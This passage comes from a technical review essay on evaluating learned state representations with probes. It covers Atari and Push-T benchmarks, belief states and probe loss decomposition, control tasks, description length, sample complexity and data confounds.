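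The autoencoder's poor result is consistent with the task scores of Raffin and colleagues, where an autoencoder also did worse than random weights. Anand and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's trouble with small objects to its training objective, which hardly penalizes a network for getting the few pixels of a ball or missile wrong.

The benchmark scores each variable separately, so it can show how a method fails. The game Boxing displays a clock, and a network can recognize which frames belong together almost perfectly from the clock alone. CPC seems to have learned to do this. Its representation gave an F1 of 0.79 for the clock, but only 0.19 and 0.04 for the player's horizontal and vertical position. Pixel prediction showed the opposite pattern, with 0.27 for the clock and 0.54 and 0.43 for the player. ST-DIM scored 0.92 for the clock and 0.56 and 0.37 for the player. An average over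 the variables would have hidden most of these differences, and a researcher who knows which variable is missing has a much better idea of how to change the training.

Anand and colleagues base their benchmark on the stated premise that an encoder capturing the important parts of an environment's state will help with many tasks, such as controlling an agent, following objects and predicting what comes next. The premise is plausible, but they don't test it by training agents on the encoders.

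The paper comes closest to testing this premise in an appendix, where Anand and colleagues probed the representations of agents trained for 50 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The mean F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames, and the trained agents scored lower in 20 of the 22 games. Some agents had barely learned to play, and those trained on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture earned no points. But the Pong agent averaged the maximum of 21 points, and its representation had an F1 of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the untrained network. An agent can evidently play very well without keeping the state in a form that a linear classifier can read. This doesn't refute the premise, since keeping the state in that form might help with many tasks without being necessary for any of them. Anand and colleagues call the result preliminary.

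### Revisions to the benchmark

In *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari* (2020), Tupper and Neshatian preferred probes to training agents. This was partly because probes take less computation, and partly because different reinforcement learning algorithms suit different games, so the choice of algorithm may bias the comparison.

They also found a flaw in the benchmark's classifiers. With 256 separate classes, a probe that misplaces the ball by one pixel gets the same penalty as one that misplaces it by 100. For position variables, they replaced classification with regression and reported R². They also gave each probe a hidden layer, reasoning that the networks that choose an agent's actions can also extract nonlinearly encoded information.

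With these changes, they compared three kinds of autoencoder in four games, using representations of 10 to 100 numbers. The simplest kind did best overall, although they had expected the two variational kinds to have advantages. They also found that the quality of the reconstructed images could be a misleading guide to the quality of the representation.

Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, brought the benchmark closer to the setting of Guo and colleagues by hiding part of every frame behind random noise. With 40% of each frame hidden, ST-DIM's F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.34 (they used a slightly different set of 20 games). When they also hid parts of the frames while pretraining the encoder, the score recovered to 0.64. The supervised network was supposed to indicate the best achievable score but scored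 only 0.33, so it was not an upper limit in this case. A supervised baseline's score depends on how well its own training goes.

### State probes in latent world models

In 2026, it became standard for papers on latent world models to state in a sentence or two the argument that Guo and colleagues had made at length. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) notes that planning success "does not directly characterize the physical information contained in the latent representation". Yu, Hu and Xu introduce their probes in nearly the same way in *QQWorld* (2026). Both papers modify LeWorldModel and adopt its test, in which Maes and colleagues train linear and multilayer probes on Push-T to predict the pusher's location and the block's location and angle.

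The models differ most in how well probes recover the angle. For LeWorldModel, the correlation between the predicted and true angle is 0.902 with a linear probe and 0.990 with a multilayer probe. The corresponding figures are 0.745 and 0.972 for PLDM, an older world model that also learns its encoder from scratch, and 0.979 and 0.995 for DINO-WM, whose encoder learned from about 124 million images.

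The choice between linear and multilayer probes can change which model looks better. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), the original LeWorldModel does better on the block's angle with a linear probe, but the new model does better with multilayer probes. Similarly, the model in *Sub-JEPA* is slightly worse than LeWorldModel on the angle with a linear probe, but not with a multilayer one. Linear probes may have difficulty partly because some papers, such as *GOLeWM* (2026), record the angle as a single number. That number jumps when the block completes a full turn, and a linear probe can't reproduce the jump from a representation that changes smoothly as the block rotates.

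On Push-T, multilayer probes now score close to the maximum. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, LeWorldModel and QQWorld both have correlations of at least 0.999 for the two locations and 0.996 for the angle. Their planning success rates are 84.7% and 91.0%, respectively, with a standard deviation of about six points over six seeds. The probes confirm that the representation kept all three quantities under the new training objective, but with scores this high, they can hardly show that one model is better than another.

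Probes are more informative when a new objective does make the encoder lose information. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train an encoder so that a second network can infer the agent's action from the representations before and after it. This prevents collapse and encourages the encoder to keep what the agent can control. On Push-T, a linear probe of their model predicts the pusher's position with an R² of 0.993, compared with 0.954 for a model that uses LeWorldModel's objective. But for the block's orientation, the R² is only 0.664, compared with 0.931, and a multilayer probe doesn't close the gap (0.882 against 0.987). The two models plan about equally well on Push-T, so the success rate doesn't reveal this loss. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that other tasks need, though they regard this as "a feature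 rather than a bug".

Probes can also narrow down the cause of a poor task score. LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM at Two-Room, a simple navigation task. Maes and colleagues suggested that its training objective might produce a less structured representation in such a simple environment. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained a model with the same objective, a linear probe predicted the agent's position with an R² of 0.996. If the original model was similar, it also encoded the position, and the fault could lie in how the representation arranges positions, in the predictor or in the planner.

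Probe scores need careful interpretation when the encoder's training involved the state variables themselves. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports an R² of 0.874 for the physical state in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, compared with 0.744 for LeWorldModel. The difference is larger with only 1% of the probe's training data, at 0.610 against 0.268. But PhyLatent was trained with related physical quantities as targets, so the paper treats the probe as a measure of what is decodable, not as independent validation.

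A probe on the encoder's output also doesn't test the other half of a latent world model, the predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a world model as faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is that two observations get the same representation only if their true states are the same. The second is that the predicted next representation equals the one the encoder computes after the action is taken. They test the first condition with probes, comparing each probe's error with that of a probe trained on shuffled targets. For the second, they let the model predict many steps ahead without new observations and calculate the R² between the predicted and actual representations.

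The researchers applied both tests to LeWorldModel and to two agents that learn from rewards, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on three simple control problems, including a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The two reward-trained agents could earn high rewards even when their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. With camera images as input, the models often estimated velocities poorly, even though TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received three frames at a time. The researchers concluded that none of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

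Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also planned with the true cart-and-pole simulator, damaging one part at a time to check what each measure can detect. When they left the state perfectly readable and added noise only to the predicted transitions, the reward fell while the R² of every probe stayed at 1.

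## Whether the right answer is the true state or the agent's uncertainty about it

No encoder can distinguish two hallways from identical images, so none can meet Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's requirement that a faithful model keep different states apart. Even an agent that remembered everything it had seen could not tell which hallway it was in. Its best guess would be wrong half the time when scored against the true state, but a probability of one half for each hallway would exactly match the belief state.

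An evaluator who scores a probe by cross-entropy can use the true state as the label and still test for the agent's belief, because predicting that belief gives the lowest expected loss.

### The two parts of a probe's loss

For a single history h, let b(x) be the exact belief and q(x) the probability that the probe gives to state x. The probe's expected loss is then the average of −ln q(x), weighted by b(x). Writing −ln q(x) as −ln b(x) + ln(b(x)/q(x)) splits that average in two:

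Σₓ b(x) · (−ln q(x)) = Σₓ b(x) · (−ln b(x)) + Σₓ b(x) · ln(b(x)/q(x))

Averaged over all histories, this becomes:

expected probe loss = H(x | h) + E[ KL(b ‖ q) ]

The first term is the entropy of the state given the history, which measures how uncertain an ideal observer would remain. It depends on the environment and on where the agent has been, and no encoder or probe can reduce it. The second term is the expected KL divergence from the belief b to the prediction q, which is the extra loss from using q when the right probabilities are b. It is never negative and is zero only when the probe's predictions match the belief.

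The probe sees the representation z and not the history, so the second term has two possible sources:

E[ KL(b ‖ q) ] = [ H(x | z) − H(x | h) ] + E[ KL(p(x | z) ‖ q) ]

The part in square brackets is information about the state that the encoder lost. The rest comes from the probe failing to use what z contains. In *Neural belief states for partially observed domains*, Moreno, Humplik and colleagues count any summary z of the history h as a belief state if p(x | z) = p(x | h), which makes the bracketed part zero.

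### The two hallways in numbers

Suppose the agent spends 15 steps inside its hallway and then five steps near the exit, where it can see which hallway it is in. Before the exit, the agent's belief is one half for each hallway, so the lowest possible expected loss is −½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Once the agent sees the exit, the lowest possible loss is zero. A loss of 0.693 is therefore the best possible at step 10, but at step 18 it is no better than a probe would get without the view.

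| Probe's predictions | Loss before exit | Loss at exit | Mean loss | Mean KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief | 0.693 | 0 | 0.520 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Even split all the way | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.173 | 50% |
| 90% on an arbitrary hallway, then certain of the right one | 1.204 | 0 | 0.903 | 0.383 | 62.5% |

The lowest mean loss any probe could achieve here is 0.520, not zero. Accuracy can't distinguish the first row from the third because an arbitrary guess is right half the time, regardless of the confidence assigned to it.

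An even split before the exit is also weak evidence of a belief state. A probe trained on a representation containing no information would give the same answer, because it would learn from its training data that the hallways are equally common. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the change in prediction once the agent could look out is better evidence. In their near-symmetric room, faint lights distinguish the sides, so an even split counts against the representation.

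A probe can give a spread-out prediction even when the observations leave no uncertainty. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a text map that showed its position, the walls, a key and a door, so the exact belief had an entropy of zero. Probes on the model's activations still produced predictions with a mean entropy of 1.49 before the model reasoned about its move and 2.09 afterwards. For states outside the probes' training data, the figures were 2.79 and 3.02. That spread must come from the activations or the probes, not from any uncertainty in the agent's situation.

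Squared error tests less of the belief than cross-entropy does. For a given history, the expected squared error is the variance of the state under the belief plus the squared distance between the probe's guess and the belief's mean. The best guess for the two hallways is therefore a point in the wall between them. Before the exit, a probe for the hallway's coordinate can't get an R² above 0, even from a perfect representation. Having the probe output a variance as well as a mean helps only with some beliefs. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) includes a task with a hidden integer from 1 to 50, where the belief can put probability on only the odd numbers or only the even numbers, leaving gaps that a mean and a variance can't express.

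### Measuring what an explorer has learned

The entropy term depends on what the agent has seen, so an agent that chooses where to go can reduce it. Azar and colleagues could therefore use the probe's cross-entropy to measure exploration in *World Discovery Models*. They called it the "discovery loss" and calculated it separately for each object in the world.

The NDIGO agent gets no reward from the environment. It earns an internal reward when its latest observation improves its prediction of an observation a few steps later. The reward is the prediction loss without the latest observation minus the loss with it. Watching random noise therefore earns the agent almost nothing, because noise doesn't help it predict what comes next. An agent rewarded for prediction error itself can earn reward indefinitely by watching noise.

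In the first experiment, the world had five rooms and the agent saw a window of five by five cells. One room contained an object that stayed still, and another contained an object that jumped to a random cell at every step. Over episodes of 400 steps, the version of NDIGO that looked four steps ahead had the still object in view for 300 steps on average and the jumping one for 1.4. The agent rewarded for prediction error saw the still object for 0.1 steps and the jumping one for 158. NDIGO's discovery loss for the still object was less than a tenth of the best rival method's.

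This doesn't show that NDIGO had a better encoder. An agent that almost never sees an object can't know where it is, however good its memory, so much of its loss would be entropy. Azar and colleagues wanted to know how much of the world the agent had discovered, so finding an object and remembering it both counted. Someone comparing encoders would have to give them the same histories. The visit counts help to separate finding from remembering. So does a test with two objects that bounced between walls, where the probe could still follow one of them, with small errors, after the agent had left to look at the other.

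The unavoidable part of the loss also appeared in a maze where an object jumped to a random place whenever the agent touched it. The average discovery loss was higher there than in the experiments with still objects, and Azar and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictable jumps.

### Comparing representations with exact beliefs

In small environments, researchers can calculate the belief and compare the representation with it directly. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether a network trained only to predict reward would learn beliefs. They simulated two tasks from earlier experiments with mice, in which a drink arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after a smell. In the second task, the drink fails to arrive in 10% of trials, so the longer the wait, the more likely it is that none is coming. The researchers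 described the task with 25 hidden states, so the exact belief is a list of 25 probabilities.

For each task, they trained 12 recurrent networks of 50 units to output a single number, the expected future reward. A linear map from the trained networks' activity predicted the exact beliefs with an R² of 0.61 in the first task and 0.67 in the second, up from 0.38 and 0.41 before training. They also trained decoders to predict the true state, and used the score of the exact belief as the ceiling. The trained networks came close to that ceiling, and the remaining distance is the KL term in the loss decomposition.

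Networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately, but their activity was much less like the beliefs. So the task doesn't require a full belief state, as expected from value equivalence. Beliefs could also be decoded well from some untrained networks, so Hennig and colleagues also compared how the activity changed over time. The exact belief takes longer to return to its resting state after a smell than after a drink. Every trained network in their main comparison showed the same difference, and the untrained ones did not. I find that more convincing than the R² alone.

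Training on prediction alone can have a similar effect. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from small random processes with known hidden states. In one process, different beliefs often imply the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network could drop the distinction at its output. Distances between the beliefs decoded from the network still matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² of 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² of 0.31). The researchers had to combine activity from all the layers because the last layer alone didn't hold the full belief.

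Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, trained five types of recurrent network to choose actions by estimating the Q-function, which gives the best achievable return after each action. During training, they estimated the mutual information between each network's internal state and the belief. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, however the network stores the belief.

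Their simplest task was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 steps long. The first observation shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember it. As the networks learned, the return and the mutual information both rose, with a rank correlation of 0.64. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum return. The best ones had about 6.5 bits, close to the ceiling of log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 for a maze with 102 non-terminal states.

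In that maze, though, an agent that remembers its history always knows where it is, so its belief and the true state are the same. A version in which 30% of moves go in a random direction is a more relevant test, and the rank correlation there was again 0.64. In two continuous tasks, where an agent has to climb a mountain using noisy altitude readings, it was 0.30 and 0.62. Some of this correlation may arise because both quantities rise during training, but in the mazes the types of network with higher returns also tended to have more mutual information at the same stage of training.

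Lambrechts and colleagues then added random variables that did not affect the reward. During training, the networks' mutual information with beliefs about these variables fell, while their mutual information with beliefs about the relevant variables rose.

### Decoding in both directions

All these measures test whether the belief can be recovered from the representation. A network that stored its entire history would pass, since the history determines the belief. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) therefore also tests whether the representation can be recovered from the belief, using an earlier method by Mikulik and colleagues.

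The tiger task shows why it matters whether a map runs from network to belief or from belief to network. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger for a small penalty, and hears the correct side 80% of the time. Hearing "left" once gives a belief of 0.8 that the tiger is on the left. Hearing "left, left, right" also gives 0.8, because one "right" cancels one "left". A network that stores the sounds in order has different internal states for these two histories. A map from network to belief can send both states to 0.8, but a map from belief to network can't recover the network's state, because 0.8 is consistent with both.

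Kuo and colleagues trained a small network for each direction and measured the mean squared error of the mapped states and the change in return when an agent acts on those states. They compared two kinds of meta-reinforcement learning agent, which train on many versions of a task so that they can adapt to a new one, across six classes of task. The conventional agent learned its representation from reward alone, while the other learned it by predicting the next observation and reward.

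| Task | Direction of map | Conventional agent | Predictive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving tiger, 80% accurate sounds | Network to belief | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accurate sounds | Belief to network | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| Oracle bandit | Network to belief | 0.065 | 0.0008 |
| Oracle bandit | Belief to network | 0.513 | 0.023 |

These are squared errors for the layer that feeds each agent's policy. In the moving-tiger task, both agents came close to the best possible return, and ordinary decoding scored the conventional agent slightly better. Only the reverse map showed that the conventional agent's representation was much further from a compact belief. In the oracle bandit, where one low-reward option reveals which of ten others has the highest reward, the conventional agent also failed to learn the best policy.

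One weakness of the reverse error is that, as a squared error on network activity, it depends partly on how large that activity is. It also penalizes a network for keeping extra information, which may do no harm on the current task. Kuo and colleagues report a benefit from the predictive agent's training. When they trained both agents with sounds that were 70% accurate and tested them at 80%, the predictive agent's return was −15.9 and the conventional agent's was −25.6. But the agents had different training objectives, so the compact representation may not fully explain the difference.

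### When the exact belief is out of reach

Calculating the belief requires the true probabilities of transitions and observations, and usually a small set of states. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For a slot machine with two arms and unknown odds, the exact belief depends only on four counts, the number of pulls and payouts for each arm. Without a shortcut, the calculation grows quickly. An agent that can be in any of 100 cells and face any of four directions has 400 possible states, but adding five objects that could each be in any cell raises the total to four trillion. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) describes the exact update as intractable when the state space is large or continuous.

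The usual substitute is a particle filter, which represents the belief by a large collection of possible states. It moves each state forward through a simulator and favours those that fit the new observation. *POrTAL* (2025) points out that one version needs only a simulator it can run, not explicit formulas for the simulator's probabilities. Lambrechts and colleagues used a particle filter for their mountain tasks. The filter has errors of its own, so a difference between the representation and the particles may not be due to the encoder.

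An evaluator who only wants to rank encoders often doesn't need the belief. If two encoders receive the same histories, the entropy term is the same for both and cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. In the terrain environment of Guo and colleagues, the same random policy gathered the data for every method, so the gap of 0.242 nats between frame prediction and 30-step action-conditioned CPC is a rough estimate of the difference in their KL terms.

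To estimate how much of a probe's loss is avoidable, the evaluator can train the strongest available network to predict the true state from the full history. The network's expected loss can't be lower than the entropy of the state given that history, so it is an upper limit on the unavoidable loss. If the network has a loss of 0.6 on new episodes and a probe on the encoder has a loss of 0.9 on the same episodes, then at least 0.3 of the probe's loss was avoidable, apart from sampling error. The remaining 0.6 could be genuine uncertainty, or information that the stronger network also did not extract.

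## Whether a probe measures the representation or its own training

If a network trained on the full history sets the standard for a probe, an encoder can never beat that standard. It computes its representation from what the agent has observed and done, so it can lose information about the hidden state but can't add any. This is the data processing inequality. For any representation z that is a function of the history h,

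I(x; z) ≤ I(x; h),

where I is the mutual information with the hidden state x. For an encoder that takes single images, the same holds with the image in place of h. A large enough probe on the raw pixels could contain a copy of the encoder as its first layers, so the best pixel probe does at least as well as the best probe on the representation. An evaluator with an unlimited probe and unlimited data would never find a reason to train an encoder.

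Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* about BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Two different sentences almost never get identical vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, any image encoder that gives different images different vectors, even an untrained one, keeps all the information in the images, so an ideal probe would score all such encoders the same.

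Real probes are not ideal. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore limits the predictor to a family V, such as all linear maps, and defines the usable information as

I_V(z → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | z).

H_V(x | z) is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach with z, and H_V(x) is the lowest without z. R² is a special case of usable information. Computation, such as decryption, can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality because processing can make existing information easier to use without creating new information.

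This definition still assumes that the evaluator finds the best predictor in the family, and finding it takes data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measured what a learner can extract after a given number of labelled examples. With very few examples, BERT's large vectors gave the learner less information than a simple categorical distribution did, because the learner overfitted.

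A probe score measures how easily a particular probe can extract the state, given its size, training data and loss. Changing any of these can change which representation scores best.

### The Push-T probe table

Maes and colleagues report two kinds of probe and two measures for each of three variables in Push-T:

| Variable | Model | Linear probe, error | Linear probe, r | Multilayer probe, error | Multilayer probe, r |
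|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher's position | DINO-WM | 1.888 | 0.977 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| | PLDM | 0.090 | 0.955 | 0.014 | 0.993 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.052 | 0.974 | 0.004 | 0.998 |
| Block's position | DINO-WM | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| | PLDM | 0.122 | 0.938 | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.029 | 0.986 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Block's angle | DINO-WM | 0.050 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 0.995 |
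| | PLDM | 0.446 | 0.745 | 0.056 | 0.972 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.187 | 0.902 | 0.021 | 0.990 |

For the pusher's position, DINO-WM has by far the highest mean squared error of the three models with a linear probe, 36 times LeWorldModel's. Yet it also has the highest correlation with a linear probe and the lowest mean squared error with a multilayer probe.

When a variable has a variance of 1 and a linear probe fits it as well as possible, the squared error equals 1 − r². All six linear results for LeWorldModel and PLDM match this formula to within 0.002, so the variables were almost certainly on that scale. For DINO-WM and the pusher's position, the formula gives an error of 0.045. The other 1.84 of the reported error must come from predictions with the wrong offset or scale, which does not affect the correlation.

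A linear probe with a constant term can correct both of those by adjusting its own weights, so the problem probably lies in how the researchers fitted or tested this probe, not in DINO-WM's representation. Their description of the probes omits the size, the amount of training data and the split, so the cause is unclear. Size could matter because DINO-WM represents each image with about 200 times as many vectors as LeWorldModel, and a linear probe that reads them all has far more weights to fit.

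The same thing happens in the task with a robot arm and a cube. For the rotation of the arm's gripper, DINO-WM's linear probe error is 3.317, whereas always guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. But its correlation is 0.828, compared with 0.124 for LeWorldModel and 0.056 for PLDM.

In the navigation task Two-Room, the linear probe seems to have measured a real difference between the models. Its correlation for the agent's position is 0.824 for DINO-WM and 0.996 for the other two models. A multilayer probe raises DINO-WM's correlation to 0.999. All three models encode the position, but it is harder to extract from DINO-WM.

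### Control tasks

One remedy is to test what the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. Their test works as follows:

1. Give every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45, and keep that tag wherever the word appears.
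2. Train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags from the same vectors.
3. Measure both probes on held-out sentences and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Grammar doesn't help with random tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
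| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorize nearly everything. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by accuracy than by selectivity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

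For an agent in a maze, an evaluator could give each cell a random colour and train a probe to name the colour of the agent's cell. For continuous variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio instead of a difference:

probe error reduction = 1 − error on the real task ÷ error on the control task

Its control task shuffles the targets across all examples. This is a weaker test of memorization, because nothing the probe memorizes about one example helps it with another. The probe can do no better on held-out data than predict the mean, so with squared errors the ratio is close to an ordinary R².

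Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction behind selectivity. In their view, if a probe can learn the task from a representation, the representation contains the information, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. That is right if the goal is to estimate the total information. But by their own argument, no encoder's output can have a higher total than its input, and they acknowledge that the field needs a better definition of ease of extraction.

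Another proposed control alters the representation and leaves the labels alone. A control function c removes some of the information in the representation z, and the gain is I(x; z) − I(x; c(z)). When c reduced BERT's vectors to the identity of each word, the full vectors held measurably more information about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. An evaluator could similarly test an agent's memory by comparing its representation with one computed from the current image alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent, as long as the control is random.

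*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a problem that I think is more serious. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which should have made it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain what the control task needs. Random tags depend only on the word's identity, which a good representation may well encode. Similarly, if an encoder stores an agent's position very precisely, a probe could easily learn arbitrary colours for the cells, and the encoder would get a lower selectivity score as a result.

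### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort of training the probe as part of the score. Suppose two people both have the representations, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With the "online" version of their method, they proceed like this:

1. They agree on a probe, its random seed and its training procedure.
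2. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any model, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has every label.

The total is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

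where pᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 80 labels, each naming one of 100 grid cells, split into blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. The first block takes 66 bits for any encoder. If the probe on encoder A then takes 3, 2 and 1 bits per label in the later blocks, the total is 176 bits. If the probe on encoder B takes 6, 4 and 1, the total is 246. Both probes end up equally good, but the probe on A needs less data to reach that level.

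The other version of the method transmits the probe's weights directly. Its length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p(x | z) ],

where α is a distribution over weights that both people agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term is the price of describing the probe, so a complicated probe costs more. The two versions gave similar results in Voita and Titov's experiments.

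The clearest case is ELMo's bottom layer, where a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. By accuracy alone, the random tags looked better encoded, but their description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags. Description length also ranked ELMo's upper two layers consistently across random seeds, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the seed.

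Description length also depends on the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, found that the bottom layer of ELMo gave the shortest code with 461 labels (885 nats, against 1,009 and 1,018 for the layers above) but the longest with 474,838 labels (92,403 nats, against 52,649 and 65,469).

If the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label, the code for the labels keeps getting longer as the dataset grows. Under partial observability, a long code may therefore mostly reflect what the agent could not have known.

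### How much data a probe needs

Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing the quality of the result and measuring the data required to reach it. Let L(n) be the expected loss of a probe trained on n labelled examples. The evaluator chooses a loss ε that counts as success, and the ε sample complexity is

εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε.

Their second measure, surplus description length, adds up how far the loss exceeds ε along the way:

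SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

One study compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the output of a network trained on photographs of objects, and the output of a variational autoencoder trained on the digits.

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
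| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

With 60 examples, the autoencoder was the best of the three and the pixels were the worst. With 31,936, the pixels had overtaken the autoencoder, as the data processing inequality implies they eventually must if the probe is strong enough. The network trained on photographs reached the target with about a ninth of the data that the pixels needed. That reduction is a better measure of a representation's usefulness than its accuracy at either size. PhyLatent's test with 1% of the probe's training data was a rough version of this comparison.

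Someone has to choose ε, and the choice can change the ranking. In the digit experiment, a target of 0.8 would have put the autoencoder first, because it had reached that target with 60 examples and the network trained on photographs had not. Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target, which also keeps the target from falling below the unavoidable loss.

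They acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe's architecture and training procedure, and that ordinary validation accuracy may be the right choice when the amount of data is fixed. The measures can also require many labels, which is a minor problem in a simulator but a major one on a physical robot.

### Confounds in the data

A probe can pass all of these tests and still mislead, because they take its data as given.

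A probe can partly predict a variable that the encoder doesn't store if that variable correlates with one it does store. In Push-T, the pusher spends much of its time next to the block, so a probe could make decent guesses about the block from an encoder that stored only the pusher's position. The remedy is a control task that keeps the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict which of a language model's hidden states will succeed when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the chain.

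The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other. For Push-T, an evaluator could group frames by the pusher's position and shuffle the block's positions within each group.

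The split between training and test data can also inflate a probe's score, because neighbouring frames of a recorded episode are nearly identical. If an evaluator sets aside a random 20% of all frames for testing, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A large probe can then score well by memorizing the training frames. Assigning each episode entirely to the training set or the test set solves this.

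Even new episodes may be too similar to the training episodes. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested this with probes for the direction from which a camera views two spheres. The centres of the spheres stay at the same two pixels in every rendered image, so their positions don't reveal the viewing direction. Ding fitted linear probes to eight frozen vision models, using cameras on six circular paths through 33 scenes, and tested the probes on eight other scenes. The probes predicted the cosine and sine of the angle because the angle itself jumps at a full turn.

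The test also included four elliptical paths. Part of each ellipse stays close to where the training cameras had been, and part does not. Ding scored these parts separately, and compared the vision models with a small network that received only simple measurements, such as the apparent size of each sphere and the shape of its shadow. The average errors in degrees were as follows (chance is 90):

| Input to the probe | Training paths, new scenes | New paths, near training cameras | New paths, far from training cameras |
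|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| PixArt-α (an image generator) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (an image generator) | 6.9 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Simple measurements | 3.6 | 2.4 | 63.4 |

Tests on new scenes, or on new camera paths near the old ones, could not distinguish a large vision model from a few measurements of spheres and shadows. Far from the training cameras, the measurements failed, while the errors for seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 9 degrees. Holding out camera paths is not enough by itself. When Ding fitted the probes on small circles and tested them on large ones, the simple measurements had a lower error than PixArt-α (5.6 degrees against 8.4).

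Ding ran two further controls on a different probe, which works in reverse, predicting PixArt-α's features from the viewing direction. It explained 71% of the variance in new scenes, and none when the labels were shuffled. PixArt-α processes images with added noise, and in the main experiment all views of a scene had the same noise. With separate noise for each view, the explained variance fell to 34%, so the 71% applies only to matched noise. The drop doesn't mean that the probe had been reading the noise, since separate noise adds variation that no viewing direction could explain.

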